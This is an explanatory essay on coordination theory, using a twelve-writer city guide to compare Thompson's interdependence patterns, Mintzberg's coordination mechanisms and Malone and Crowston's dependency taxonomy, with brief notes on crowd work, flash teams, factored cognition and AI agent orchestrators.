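# When Divided Work Needs a Manager: Task Interdependence and Coordination Theory, from Crowd Work to AI Agents

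## Divided work and the question it raises about managers

Coordination theory is the study of how activities that depend on one another fit together. It draws on economics, computer science and, above all, organization theory, which examines how firms, agencies and other groups divide their work and combine the results. A central practical question is when a group can run on rules, plans and conversation, and when it needs a manager. A manager, or central coordinator, is a person or program that has more information about the overall project than the workers do and can change who does what. Computer scientists took up the question when they began to split projects among paid strangers on the internet, and teams of AI agents have raised it again.

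### Why people divide work, and what dividing it costs

Adam Smith gave the classic reasons for dividing work, and *The Future of Crowd Work* (Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, 2013) restates them for online labor. More people can work at the same time, each can specialize, and nobody loses time switching between tasks.

Work needs coordination as soon as a second person joins. Mintzberg's *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979), a synthesis of research on how organizations arrange themselves, opens with a fictional potter, Ms. Raku. She works alone in her basement, wedging the clay and forming, glazing and firing the pots, and has nothing to coordinate because she does every step herself. When orders exceed what she can make, she hires an assistant, and the two coordinate by talking. Talking is still enough with five people in the studio, partly because the three newest trained at the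 same pottery school. With seven people, it no longer is. Somebody trips over a pail of glaze and breaks five pots, and a batch of hanging planters is mistakenly glazed fuchsia. Ms. Raku then makes her first assistant a full-time studio manager.

Mintzberg notes that seven people have 21 possible channels between pairs. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so twelve people have 66. These are maximums, since many pairs may have nothing to coordinate.

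Two pieces of work are interdependent when the result of one depends on how the other is done. Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities, so work without interdependence needs no coordination. Any extra activity that manages a dependency counts as a coordination mechanism, whether it is a standard, a schedule, a market or a manager's decision. Finding a dependency therefore shows that the work needs some coordination mechanism, but not necessarily a manager.

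### Twelve strangers and a city guide

Suppose twelve strangers have to write a 96-page city guide. Some of the work is easy to divide. One person can describe the noodle bars near the station while another covers the cafés at the harbor, and neither needs to read the other's listings. This is pooled interdependence, in which the parts contribute separately to the whole and no work passes between them.

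Other work must be done in order. Somebody must research a neighborhood before anybody can write about it, and the editor can't start until there is a text to edit. This is sequential interdependence, in which one part's output is another part's input, but not the reverse.

The walking routes are harder to coordinate. If the old-town walk ends at the cathedral, the hill walk should start nearby, and the two should not use the same lanes. When the hill walk's writer moves its starting point, the old-town walk needs a new ending, which may spoil the hill walk's first half hour. Here the interdependence is reciprocal, because each part's output is an input to the other and the work goes back and forth. The names of all three patterns come from the organization theorist James Thompson (1967). *Coordination* (Rice, Zackrison and Seibold, 2017) ranks them in that order, from least to most complex.

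Finally, all the chapters share the same 96 pages. Even though no text passes between the museum chapter and the nightlife chapter, an extra page for either leaves one less for the other chapters. Malone and Crowston list several ways to divide a limited resource, including first come first served, budgets, bidding and a managerial decision. A budget would give each of the twelve writers eight pages. Under first come first served, the fastest writer could take thirty. Both methods keep the total at 96 pages but produce very different guides.

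### What a manager can do that a rule, a schedule or a conversation cannot

Rules cover situations that somebody foresaw, schedules set the order and dates of work, and conversation lets people settle what they already know to be a matter between them. Suppose that, two weeks before printing, the city closes its main museum for three years. Under the eight-page rule, the museum chapter still gets eight pages, and under the schedule it still goes to the editor on Thursday. The museum writer could call a colleague but wouldn't know which one, having no way of knowing that good material is being cut from the markets chapter for lack of room, or that the walking routes are a person short. Someone who can see all of this and has the authority can give six pages to the markets and move the museum writer to the routes.

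The closure is an exception, a situation that the rules or the plan did not cover and that someone must decide how to handle. Mintzberg's *Structure in Fives* says that even in the most automated factory, machines break down and employees fail to show up, so supervisors have to intervene. It adds that workers must be free to deal with unexpected problems themselves. A manager is therefore only one of the people who could decide what to do about an exception.

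By definition, a manager has a wider view of the work and the power to change it, but the job title guarantees neither. *Global Coherence* (2026), a theoretical paper about teams of AI agents, treats leadership as holding constraints. Every constraint that spans several roles needs an owner that can see all of it and refuse changes that break it. Otherwise, the designer has to split it into local limits. On this analysis, a lead agent that receives only summaries from the others is just one more participant with a partial view. The owner can also be software. For the city guide, it could be a shared ledger that rejects any claim to pages beyond page 96, while the eight-page allotment splits the same constraint into local limits. But the paper points out that such software can reject an invalid proposal and cannot make anyone propose a valid one. The ledger would protect the page total, but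 it would not detect that the markets deserve the museum's pages.

### Four options that are easily confused

Arguments about managers often run together four different choices.

The simplest option is not to divide the work. If one author writes the whole guide, there are no disputes over pages, and the routes fit together because the same person planned them all. But the guide takes longer to write, perhaps twelve times as long, and the author may know nothing about nightclubs. The work can also be partly divided. Walden Yan of the AI company Cognition, writing in 2026 about software projects, favors setups in which several agents contribute ideas but only one does the writing.

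Another choice is to rely on an architect, meaning whoever divides the work and sets the interfaces between the parts before it begins. Mintzberg calls this standardization and says that it achieves coordination "on the drawing board". An architect can specify the process, as in the assembly instructions for a child's toy, or only the output, as when a potter's assistant has to deliver clay in four-pound lumps but may prepare it as he likes. Training coordinates work less directly, so that a surgeon and an anesthesiologist hardly need to talk while removing an appendix. In a bakery Mintzberg once observed, the designer of a turntable had coordinated the work of a man who ladled cherry, blueberry or apple filling into the pie crusts it carried past him, thousands of times a day.

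An architect plans the work and can leave once it starts, but is easily mistaken for a manager because the same person often does both jobs. If a project succeeds on a good plan that nobody revised afterwards, its success is evidence for planning but little evidence about whether the workers needed a manager. Planning also has limits. Kittur and colleagues warn that one person may be unable to specify all the subtasks beforehand, and that subtasks may change as the work evolves.

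Workers can also coordinate by mutual adjustment, which means exchanging new information while they work, as two paddlers do in a canoe. Rice and colleagues distinguish mutual adjustment, which arises within the group during the work, from a manager's instructions, which come from outside the group.

The remaining option is to appoint a coordinator. Mintzberg calls this direct supervision, in which "one brain coordinates several hands". His examples are the quarterback who calls the plays and the person who calls the stroke in a war canoe of fifteen.

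Mintzberg describes how coordination changes as work grows more complicated. Small groups rely on mutual adjustment, coordinating informally among themselves. Larger groups appoint a supervisor, and organizations with more involved work turn to standards. When the work is too complicated to standardize, they return to mutual adjustment, so more complicated work does not always need more supervision. His example is the first moon landing, where thousands of specialists had to adapt to each other because nobody could be sure at the outset what needed doing. He also thinks most organizations mix all of these mechanisms. His figures for the turning points (five or six people in a pottery, fifteen in a canoe) are illustrations, not measured thresholds.

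### Crowds, flash teams, factored questions and AI agents

Four newer ways of dividing work challenge these ideas because the workers in all four may know very little about the overall task.

Microtask crowd work gives strangers on the internet short jobs that they can do without knowing the larger project. Kittur and colleagues described the typical tasks of 2013 as small, independent and homogeneous, with some lasting only seconds. A requester could give the same item to several people and use the majority answer. For more complex work, the requester needed a workflow, a sequence of tasks and handoffs fixed before work began. One worker told Kittur and colleagues that the absence of a hierarchy was among the most satisfying things about Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known microtask market. The market opened in 2005 and closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical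 Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Amazon gave no specific reason, as TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported, but AI systems had by then taken over some of the simple data tasks that the market used to supply.

Flash teams use paid experts in place of anonymous clickworkers. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2014) describes them as sequences of linked modular tasks and handoffs that software can manage. The experts join on demand and follow a predefined workflow. A flash organization also hires on demand, but it puts people into roles, teams and a hierarchy that can change as they work. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) takes the idea from film crews and disaster response teams, whose members can work together when they first meet because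 everyone knows what a grip or a strike team leader does. Any worker can propose changes to the organization's structure by editing a copy of it and submitting the edits for review by those higher up, much as programmers propose changes to shared code. Valentine and colleagues used the method for product design, software and a game. For the question about managers, the difference between the two forms is that somebody in a flash organization has the authority to change the plan after work has begun.

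Factored cognition is the attempt to solve a hard problem by splitting it into small questions, each answerable without knowledge of the whole. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organization Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of, which is too little time to learn the field. But you may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who each have fifteen minutes by their own clocks and return their answers to you immediately. Each copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, which makes up to ten thousand on the second level, and so on. (An idealized tree of this kind is called HCH.) Ought is interested in this approach because of its use in machine learning. If people deliberate through many explicit steps in narrow contexts, a model can learn to imitate the steps, and developers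 can then apply it repeatedly. Ought wants each worker's contribution to be "mostly context-free", which leaves open how much context a worker may need.

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Developers who build teams of agents commonly make one of them the orchestrator. *InconLens* (2026), a study of how to diagnose inconsistent behavior in such teams, describes an orchestrator that splits the request into intermediate goals, assigns subtasks to specialized agents, monitors progress, and decides whether to continue, revise the strategy or stop. This is close to the textbook manager's job, but developers can also choose other arrangements. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* recommends an orchestrator when the task splits clearly into bounded subtasks, and a shared state, which all agents can read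 and add to, when agents build on each other's findings. Anthropic generally advises starting with the simplest pattern that could work.

### Where the accounts part

*Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) shows how little agreement there is about when divided work needs a manager. Its system, ORCH, directs teams of firefighters, bulldozers and drones, and sorts their work by Thompson's patterns. ORCH gives a manager even to drones searching separate regions of a map, on the grounds that someone has to divide the map, prevent duplicate searches and combine the results. An architect could divide the map before takeoff, but it is debatable whether the other two tasks need a manager during the flight.

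The first dispute is about what creates the need for a manager. It may be the pattern of dependence, with back-and-forth work needing more management than separate work. It may be uncertainty, since a plan works only until something happens that it doesn't cover. It may be specialization, since people who each know one part well may come to want different things for the whole. Or it may be missing knowledge, when workers cannot tell what their colleagues know or are about to do. These causes are hard to separate by watching ordinary projects because they tend to occur together. The walking routes, for example, involve back-and-forth work, and they are also where strangers are most likely to misjudge one another.

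Back-and-forth between workers also doesn't settle by itself whether they need a manager. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026), which restates Thompson's patterns in mathematical form, bases the distinction on whether a task is monotone, meaning that new information can add to earlier conclusions but never invalidates them. Two researchers who keep sending each other bakeries for a joint list are doing a monotone task, because no new bakery makes an old one wrong. Planning the walks is not monotone, because a new starting point for the hill walk can make the old-town walk wrong.

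The other dispute is whether a better division of the work would remove the need for a manager. One person could write all the walking routes, which would then require no back-and-forth between writers. In Mintzberg's pottery example, a work-study analyst goes further and splits production into four assembly lines coordinated by standard instructions. Afterwards the firm no longer sells to craft shops, and Ms. Raku accepts orders only by the gross, mostly from discount chains. Could the twelve strangers redivide their guide so that nobody has to oversee it, and still produce the guide they set out to write?

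## Thompson on the pattern of interdependence

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson argued that the way jobs depend on one another should determine how people coordinate them, and that an organization can avoid much of this coordination by grouping people carefully. For the city guide, that means deciding which of the twelve strangers belong in one group before deciding whether anyone should supervise them.

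The book is a work of theory, with 59 numbered propositions and 34 subsidiary ones by Miner's count in *Sociological Open Systems Theory*. Miner describes them as conceptual, whereas those in March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) drew on the research of the time. Many of Thompson's propositions open with the phrase "under norms of rationality", which limits them to organizations that are trying to reach their goals efficiently. They predict what such organizations will try to do, and later researchers checked whether real organizations behave that way.

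### Three patterns, each containing the simpler ones

Thompson's three patterns (pooled, sequential and reciprocal) differ in what passes between the parts. In the reciprocal pattern, as Victor and Blackburn (1987) describe it in *Interdependence*, each unit's inputs are its own outputs, "recycled through other units". For example, a change to the hill walk comes back to that walk's writer through the old-town walk.

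Thompson also classified technologies into three matching types, which Kamps (1999) lists as mediating, long-linked and intensive. A bank uses a mediating technology because it links savers with borrowers, and its branches can serve their customers separately. An assembly line is long-linked. A hospital uses an intensive technology because the patient's response to one specialist's treatment affects what the next specialist should do.

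Reciprocal interdependence includes the sequential and pooled kinds, and sequential interdependence includes the pooled kind. When two writers pass drafts back and forth, their work is sequential at any given moment, because one is waiting for the other's text. It is also pooled, because both contribute to the same book, as the people writing café listings do. Victor and Blackburn call this nesting the "Guttman scale" quality of the typology, after a type of ranking in which anything that reaches a higher step has also passed the lower ones. If the patterns accumulate, one would expect the remedies to as well. The writers of the walks have to talk to each other, but they also need a deadline and an agreed spelling of the street names.

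### What each pattern costs to coordinate

For pooled interdependence, Thompson recommended standardization, which he defined as "rules which constrain action" to paths consistent with what others are doing (quoted in Cabri and Fioretti, 2022, *Flexibility out of standardization*). These rules work only in stable, repetitive situations. For sequential interdependence, he recommended a plan, which tolerates more change. Reciprocal interdependence calls for mutual adjustment, as in an airplane crew or between a doctor and a patient.

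Thompson expected each step up to require more communication and decisions. A listings writer can proceed, in his words, "without regard to action in other positions". In a sequence, everyone has to readjust if one person "acts improperly", so a researcher who is a week late delays the writer and then the editor. In reciprocal work, people have to adjust to each other even when nobody has made a mistake. Mutual adjustment therefore requires the most communication and decisions of the three methods, and he wanted organizations to confine it to the smallest groups they could.

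The pattern also affects how people can judge the work. Where people don't fully understand what produces a good result, Thompson expected organizations to judge a rule-bound unit by whether it follows the rules and a scheduled unit by whether it meets its quota. A unit that works by mutual adjustment can't be judged in either way, so its standing depends on how much confidence the units around it express in it. To find out whether the walks are going well, an outsider would have to ask the people who work with their writers.

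### Whom to group first

The grouping rules are in the book's fifth chapter, and *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) reproduces them with their numbers. The main rule, proposition 5.1, is that organizations group positions to minimize coordination costs. Reciprocal interdependence has the highest coordination costs, so organizations group for it first. They put people whose work goes back and forth in a common group that is local and "conditionally autonomous", meaning roughly that it can settle its own affairs within limits set from outside (5.1a). If there is no reciprocal interdependence, they group people who work in sequence (5.1b). If there is neither, they group people who do the same kind of work, because it is easier to write one set of rules for them (5.1c).

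Suppose three of the twelve strangers write the walking routes, four cover two neighborhoods in pairs of a researcher and a writer, and five write listings. The route writers come first. They get one map and may move any start or finish, as long as they stay within their pages. Each researcher then joins the writer who is waiting for the notes, and the two agree on a date. The listings writers share a template with the address, the opening hours and the price of a coffee. Of the 66 pairs who might have had to keep in touch, three must now talk continually and two must arrange a handoff.

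Real work rarely divides this neatly. Suppose one of the walks crosses the market district, and the neighborhood chapter recommends stalls in the order in which the walk passes them. If the route changes, the chapter has to change, and if the best stall closes, the route may have to change. The back-and-forth now crosses a group boundary. According to Proposition 5.2, organizations will link the groups concerned into a second-order group, again as local and autonomous as possible. Here that group would contain the three route writers and the market pair. The organization next clusters groups that depend on each other in sequence (5.3), then groups that resemble each other (5.4). Thompson had a further remedy for each kind of dependence that still crosses group boundaries.

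| Pattern | Main way to coordinate | Priority in grouping | If grouping cannot contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | Mutual adjustment | First | A second-order group, then a task force or project group |
| Sequential | Plan or schedule | After reciprocal | A committee |
| Pooled | Standard rules | Last | Rules that cut across groups, with liaison positions to link the groups to the rule-makers |

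### Where a manager enters

None of these remedies consists simply of putting a boss in charge. Mutual adjustment leaves control with the people doing the work, so it is not a form of management. Mintzberg refers readers to Charles Lindblom's work for cases where mutual adjustment coordinates better than a supervisor would.

In Thompson's scheme, the most interdependent work is done with the least direction from above, provided that it fits inside a group. Cabri and Fioretti point out that coordination by plan requires a hierarchy, because one person plans another's work and somebody has to check that it is done, whereas mutual adjustment requires none. Standards may or may not require one, because workers can agree on them themselves or have them imposed.

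Cabri and Fioretti treat Thompson's "plan" and Mintzberg's "direct supervision" as equivalent, but it is better to distinguish them when asking when work needs a manager. An architect can write the schedule for the guide and then leave. After that, a manager is useful only if the schedule breaks down and the people following it can't fix it. A writer whose researcher is a week late can probably work out a new arrangement with the researcher, but can't add another researcher to the project.

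Forming the groups also requires someone who knows which jobs depend on which. Twelve strangers don't know that, so Thompson's scheme needs at least someone to design the groups. The case for a manager who stays on becomes stronger as more dependencies cross group boundaries. Five people in a second-order group can still talk things over, but if the routes turn out to affect every chapter, that group has twelve members and 66 pairs, as many as without grouping. Cabri and Fioretti read Thompson as putting a hierarchy of managers above the basic groups to coordinate them by plan and by standard.

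Even then, a manager is not the only option. If the museum closes two weeks before printing, the closure affects the listings, the market chapter and the walks at once. Under Thompson's proposition 5.4d, a task force would handle the problem, with, say, one person from each group. Together they would know that the market chapter is short of pages and the walks are short of a writer. A manager who already knew both things would decide faster, but one who had to ask the three groups first would have little advantage over the task force except the authority to end an argument.

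Cabri and Fioretti chose software as a hard test for the scheme, because one programmer's small decision can affect everyone else's code. Programmers are therefore hard to divide into semi-independent groups, and no supervisor could follow the implications of every line. Brooks's law illustrates the difficulty. It is the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because explaining the project to them tends to take more time than they save. According to Cabri and Fioretti, the industry coped by first specifying an architecture, which fixes the modules and standardizes the information that passes between them, and then leaving programmers to adjust to one another within it.

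This is an interpretation of an industry's practice, not a controlled comparison, but it weakens Thompson's one-to-one matching of remedies to patterns, because here a standard supports reciprocal work. Cabri and Fioretti cite a similar case from Argyres's 1999 study of a military airplane whose design required thousands of designers at four contractors to interact. A standardized "technical grammar" let them make decisions with accurate expectations of each other's plans.

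### How the predictions fared

Van De Ven, Delbecq and Koenig (1976), in *Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations*, carried out one of the best-known tests of Thompson's predictions. According to Victor and Blackburn's summary, more interdependent units had more horizontal communication and more unscheduled meetings, and made less use of rules, plans and communication up and down the hierarchy. Daft and Lengel (1986) report from the same study that communication within departments rose with interdependence. These results are in the directions Thompson predicted, and they count against the idea that more interdependent work simply needs more supervision. However, they are correlations, and they describe how units coordinated, which may not have been the best way to do so.

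Van de Ven and colleagues also added a level to the scale beyond reciprocal interdependence, the team, in which mutual adjustment is constant. The three route writers would be a team in this sense if they planned all the walks together over one map instead of exchanging drafts.

One part of the result sits awkwardly with the nesting. If reciprocal work still contains sequential and pooled dependence, it should need about as many rules and plans as before, with conversation on top. In Victor and Blackburn's summary the rules and plans declined, as if conversation had replaced them. Other studies that they review don't settle the matter:

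- The Aston studies, a British research program on organizational structure, found that units with more interdependent work flows had more local authority and less formalization.
- Hrebiniak (1974) found more participation in decisions, fewer rules and less close supervision where interdependence was higher.
- Mohr (1971) found no relationship between interdependence and how participative the supervision was, though Hrebiniak used Mohr's own measure.
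- Lynch (1974) found that more interdependent units had more rules.

Victor and Blackburn conclude that the research "in general" supports Thompson. That seems fair for the shift toward sideways communication, but the findings on rules conflict. Lynch's result is the one we would expect from a strict reading of the nesting.

### A ranking without a unit of measure

Thompson's typology ranks the patterns of interdependence but does not measure how far apart they are. McCann and Galbraith asked in 1981 whether three pooled interdependencies amount to more or less than one reciprocal one, and the typology gives no way to tell. The question matters to anyone deciding how to allocate a coordinator's time. Two people who swap bakery tips for a joint list are reciprocally interdependent by the flow of work, but coordinating takes them almost no effort. Nine chapter writers competing for pages have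 only pooled interdependence, yet they may argue for weeks.

McCann and Ferry tried to measure interdependence between units in *An approach for assessing and managing inter-unit interdependence* (1979). They looked at how many different resources units exchange, how much of each, how often, in which direction, how valuable the resources are, and how long a unit can go without them before its results suffer. By this measure, a writer who needs a photograph every day depends on the photographer more than an editor who could wait an extra week for a monthly manuscript depends on its author. Victor and Blackburn object that the measure leaves out contingency. A production unit may need its materials at particular times, and a delivery at the wrong time can do as much harm as no delivery.

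Their own measure comes from social psychology. It splits what happens to a unit into three components. Reflexive control (RC) is the effect of the unit's own action on its own outcome. Fate control (FC) is the effect of the other unit's action, whatever the first unit does. Behavior control (BC) is the part that depends on the combination, as when both gain by making matching choices. A unit's dependence is then

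dependence = (FC² + BC²) / (RC² + FC² + BC²),

which runs from 0 for a fully independent unit to 1 for a fully dependent one.

Their example is an order from a new customer whose credit is doubtful. The sales manager gains 5 if the credit manager approves it and can do nothing else to affect the outcome, so the sales manager's dependence is 25/25, or 1. The credit manager loses 4 by approving a risky order and gains 2 if the two managers' decisions match. That gives 4/(16 + 4), or 0.2. (Victor and Blackburn print 0.33, which is what results if one forgets to square the numbers.)

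In terms of these components, Thompson's pooled interdependence is reflexive control alone, sequential interdependence adds fate control, and reciprocal interdependence adds behavior control. This translation preserves the nesting of his patterns, but it implies that pooled tasks have no interdependence at all. That can't be right for the city guide, whose chapters share 96 pages. Their writers have fate control over one another, because when one chapter gains a page, another loses one whatever its writer does.

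### Dependence is not the same as conflict

Thompson also wrote that the probability of conflict between groups "is directly proportional to their degree of interdependence". Victor and Blackburn's best argument is against this assumption. They compare two orders that two managers must decide on, one from a reliable customer and one from a doubtful one. For both orders, each manager's own decision is worth 6 to that manager and the colleague's decision is worth 3, so each manager's dependence is the same, 9/45 or 0.2. But with the reliable customer both managers want approval, while with the doubtful one each wants the other to make the decision the other least wants to make.

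A second index measures the difference by comparing what each manager prefers to do with what the colleague would like that manager to do. For the reliable customer it is 2(6 × 3 + 6 × 3)/(36 + 36 + 9 + 9), or 0.8. For the doubtful customer the 3s change sign and the index is −0.8. The flow of work is the same for both customers, but the managers will agree on their own about the reliable one and probably won't about the doubtful one.

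From this, Victor and Blackburn hypothesize that more dependence should call for more lateral coordination, as Thompson thought, and that more conflict of interest should call for more hierarchy. Laboratory studies of bargaining give the second hypothesis some support, since participants increasingly preferred a third party to step in as conflict grew. Where both dependence and conflict are high, Victor and Blackburn expect a matrix structure, which adds teams to an ordinary chain of command. When they wrote, nobody had measured the two indices directly in an organization, and an attempt to estimate the underlying values for automobile dealers and distributors had serious reliability problems.

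The distinction matters even without the numbers. If the three route writers share a fee for a good guide, they can plan the walks together without a manager. If the publisher pays each of them by the page, the walks depend on one another as before, but each writer wants the others to write less. The contract may then create a need for someone to decide.

### Separate work can be hard to integrate

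Pooled interdependence can also be hard to manage. In *Toward a Theory of Organizational Integration*, Castañer and Ketokivi (2018) treat the challenge of integrating units as arising from all three patterns, and ask which combinations of integrative devices are likely to work in a given task environment. Pooled work can arguably be the hardest to integrate when the rules no longer suit the task. People who exchange drafts quickly find out that something is wrong, because the next draft doesn't fit. But five listings writers who never see each other's pages can all follow the template and still recommend the same café, with nothing in their own work to alert them to the repetition. Someone has to read all five lists to catch it, though an editor could do that at the end without managing anyone in the meantime.

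The pattern may also change during the work. *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination* studied product development in nine printed circuit board operations and four aircraft hydraulic tubing operations. It found that projects typically change their coordination mechanisms over their life cycle, while ongoing operations keep theirs relatively stable. A group chosen for the first week of the city guide may be wrong for the fifth, and the person who chose it may have left by then.

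The most durable part of Thompson's account is his advice to put people whose work goes back and forth between them in the same small group before adding supervisors. Evidence that people in interdependent units talk more with their peers supports this advice, and none of the objections applies to it. The typology is much weaker as a test for whether work needs a manager, because it covers only how work flows. *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020) distinguishes task, goal and knowledge interdependence, and Thompson's three patterns cover only the first. Two route writers could work in the same small group, as he recommended, and still need a manager because they disagree about what the book should be or because neither knows what the other has promised the editor.

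## Malone and Crowston on dependencies and their remedies

Thompson matched each pattern of interdependence with one main remedy. Malone and Crowston's 1994 survey listed several remedies for each kind of dependency, and a manager's decision was only one of the options. In their approach, called coordination theory, finding out whether work needs a manager means comparing mechanisms that could do the same job.

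Their definition of coordination concerns dependencies between activities, whereas most organizational researchers had placed dependencies between people or departments, as Crowston notes in *A Taxonomy Of Organizational Dependencies and Coordination Mechanisms*. Placing them between activities lets researchers ask what happens to a dependency when somebody else takes over a task. Malone and Crowston (1990) had already concluded in *What is Coordination Theory and How Can It Help Design Cooperative Work* that coordination arises even when one person performs all the activities. By that reasoning, Mintzberg's potter was coordinating while she still worked alone, because she had to form a pot before she could glaze it. The same dependency remained when she hired an assistant, but now one person had to tell the other when the pot was ready.

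### From the list of 1994 to flow, sharing and fit

The list begins with shared resources, such as the guide's 96 pages, a machine or somebody's time.

In a producer and consumer relationship, one activity makes something that another uses. This often involves three dependencies. The first activity must finish before the second can start (prerequisite), so the second worker has to learn that it has finished. The product must get from one worker to the other (transfer), whether by truck, by email or from stock. The second worker must be able to use what arrives (usability).

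Usability is the easiest of the three to overlook. A researcher may put notes on the harbor cafés in the right folder by Thursday, as agreed, but leave the writer stuck because the notes list every price and no opening hours. The two could agree on a standard form for notes, the researcher could ask the writer what the chapter needs, or the writer could help plan the research. Manufacturers use the last approach when designers and production engineers develop a product together. The same dependency arises when volunteers have to build on each other's analysis, as in the astronomy project Galaxy Zoo Quench.

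Simultaneity constraints either require two activities to happen at the same time or forbid it. Suppose one program adds $20 to a bank account holding $100 while another adds $30. If both read the balance before either has updated it, the account ends up with $120 or $130 instead of $150. Finally, subtasks depend on each other because together they have to achieve a larger goal. Usually somebody chooses the goal and breaks it into subtasks, but Malone and Crowston point out that people sometimes notice that what they are already doing could serve a new goal.

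Malone, Crowston and colleagues (1999), in *Tools for inventing organizations*, reduced the list to three basic kinds, according to how activities produce or use a common resource. In a flow dependency, one activity produces a resource that another uses. In a sharing dependency, several activities use the same resource. In a fit dependency, several activities together produce one resource, as when separate engineers design a car's engine, transmission and body. They hypothesized that every other dependency is a special case or a combination of these. For instance, Crowston's taxonomy treats a meeting as one task that requires several people at once, so simultaneity is no longer a separate category.

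| Dependency | Later group | Example from the city guide | Candidate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Sharing | All chapters draw on the same 96 pages | First come first served, priority order, budget, bidding, managerial decision |
| Task assignment | Sharing | Somebody has to cover the nightclubs | The same five, or self-selection |
| Prerequisite | Flow | Research comes before writing | Notification, sequencing, tracking |
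| Transfer | Flow | The notes have to reach the writer | Delivery when needed, or a stock kept ready |
| Usability | Flow | The notes have to contain what the writer needs | A standard, asking the user, involving the user in the design |
| Fit | Fit | The hill walk has to start near the end of the old-town walk | Simulating the whole, assembling it often, negotiation |
| Simultaneity | Combination | Two route writers have to inspect a crossing together | Scheduling, synchronization |
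| Task and subtask | Combination | The chapters together have to make a usable guide | Choosing goals, breaking them into tasks |

Malone and colleagues regard this as a refinement of Thompson, whose followers had come to apply his types to departments rather than to the work itself. The change affects which remedies people consider. In Thompson's scheme, the walking routes are reciprocally dependent, so their writers should talk to each other. Treating the routes as a fit dependency also suggests an equivalent of Microsoft's daily build, in which programmers assemble the whole product every day to check that the pieces still work together. The route writers could redraw both walks on one map every evening and talk only when the lines don't meet.

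### Assigning work without a manager

Malone and Crowston treat assigning work as a case of resource sharing in which the scarce resource is the workers' time. The methods for dividing pages therefore also apply to assigning work, and not all of them need a manager. An editor can pick someone to cover the nightclubs, the first writer with a free week can take them, or the writers can bid. Malone and Crowston mention Murray Turoff's 1983 proposal that employees of large organizations should bid for the internal projects they want to work on. A writer who likes nightclubs could also start covering them without being assigned.

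Crowston divides task assignment into four steps: finding out what the task requires, finding out who is available, choosing someone, and getting that person to do it. In a hierarchy, the manager may already know who is available and how busy they are. In a market, the manager doesn't need to know this because bidders supply the information themselves. Managers often use tracking systems to find late tasks and press the people responsible, but Malone and Crowston suggest that this pressure might matter less if everyone on a project could see which tasks were late.

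Malone and Crowston also summarize formal models, by Malone and Smith, that compare ways to match tasks with whoever can perform them. Decentralized markets withstood processor failures much better than centralized schemes but needed more coordination. Hierarchies organized by product needed little coordination but left capacity idle, because a specialist serving one product couldn't help with another. Malone and Crowston acknowledge that these models omit many important aspects of human organizations.

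A coordination mechanism is also a task, with dependencies of its own. Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005), in *Coordination Theory*, give the example of a restaurant, where waiters manage the dependency between cooking and eating. They take orders to ensure that the kitchen makes something the customer wants, and they carry plates to transfer the food. This creates a new dependency, because the waiters have to know when the food is ready. Restaurants have handled it by having the cook shout, ring a bell, light a number on the wall or set off a pager. None of this requires a manager, but all of it takes effort or equipment that a person cooking alone at home would not need.

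### Software changes at a computer manufacturer

*A coordination theory approach to organizational process design* (Crowston, 1997) applies the method to how a large minicomputer manufacturer fixed faults in its operating system. Crowston (2005) retells the study in *The bug fixing process in proprietary and Free/Libre Open Source Software* and adds a comparison with Linux. An operating system is a good test of when divided work needs a manager because no single person can be said to know how to build one, as Crowston (1990) observes in *Modelling Coordination in Organizations*.

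The group in the study maintained about a million lines of code. Crowston held 16 interviews with 12 people: six software engineers, five members or managers of support groups, and a marketing engineer. Crowston asked what information they received, who sent it, what they did with it and who received the result, using items that had arrived that day where possible. Crowston also collected documents and checked the answers with other employees. The study's weaknesses were that some people answered with a colleague in the room and that all the data concerned the one group where Crowston had a contact.

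A customer's complaint went first to a response center, whose staff looked for it in a database of known problems. If the problem was new, a marketing engineer tried to reproduce it and find which module, or section of the program, caused it. A coordinator passed the complaint to the engineer who owned that module. The engineer diagnosed the fault, designed a fix, consulted colleagues whose code might be affected, and got management's approval. Another group rebuilt and tested the whole system. Much of this was coordination, apart from diagnosing the fault, writing the fix and rebuilding the system.

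Crowston looked for dependencies in three ways. One was to start with activities that resembled known coordination mechanisms and ask which dependencies they managed. The database search, for example, kept two people from solving the same problem. Another was to list tasks and resources and look for overlaps. Fixing two faults in one module meant changing the same code, so the company let only the module's owner change it.

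The remaining way was to look for breakdowns. A word processor made by another division once began to cause mysterious crashes. Its developers had used a low-level function of the operating system, which the operating system's programmers then changed without knowing that the other division relied on it. The company had a library of 800 to 900 documents, and the library recorded who had requested each one so that they could be warned of changes. But programmers borrowed documents and copied code, so the lists were incomplete. Engineers mostly relied on their own knowledge of who used what, which worked less well across divisions because people talked less.

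Once Crowston had found the dependencies, he could look for other ways to manage them. The company gave faults to specialists, which built up expertise but could leave one engineer overloaded and another idle. It could instead give each fault to the next free engineer, who would change whatever modules the fix required. A new support group did this during the study. Without specialists, two engineers might need the same module, so the company introduced software that let only one person at a time check out a file for editing.

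A more radical alternative was an internal market, in which engineers would read each report and bid to fix the problem it described, offering a time or a price. Crowston thought this could combine the advantages of specialists and generalists, because the best person available would get the job. But many engineers would have to read each report, and somebody would have to compare the bids. Bidders may also have reasons to misstate what they can do.

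Linux developers went further and chose their own faults to work on. Crowston found that a few of them made a large share of the changes, which many companies would dislike, and that several people might alter the same code at once. Software detected the conflicts afterwards and often resolved them. However, Linus Torvalds, who started the project, still had central authority over what went into each official release. In the project's earlier years, he became so overloaded that submissions got lost, and programmers couldn't tell whether he had rejected their work or never looked at it. Developers later adopted a shared fault database and a system for tracking changes, but Torvalds still made the official releases.

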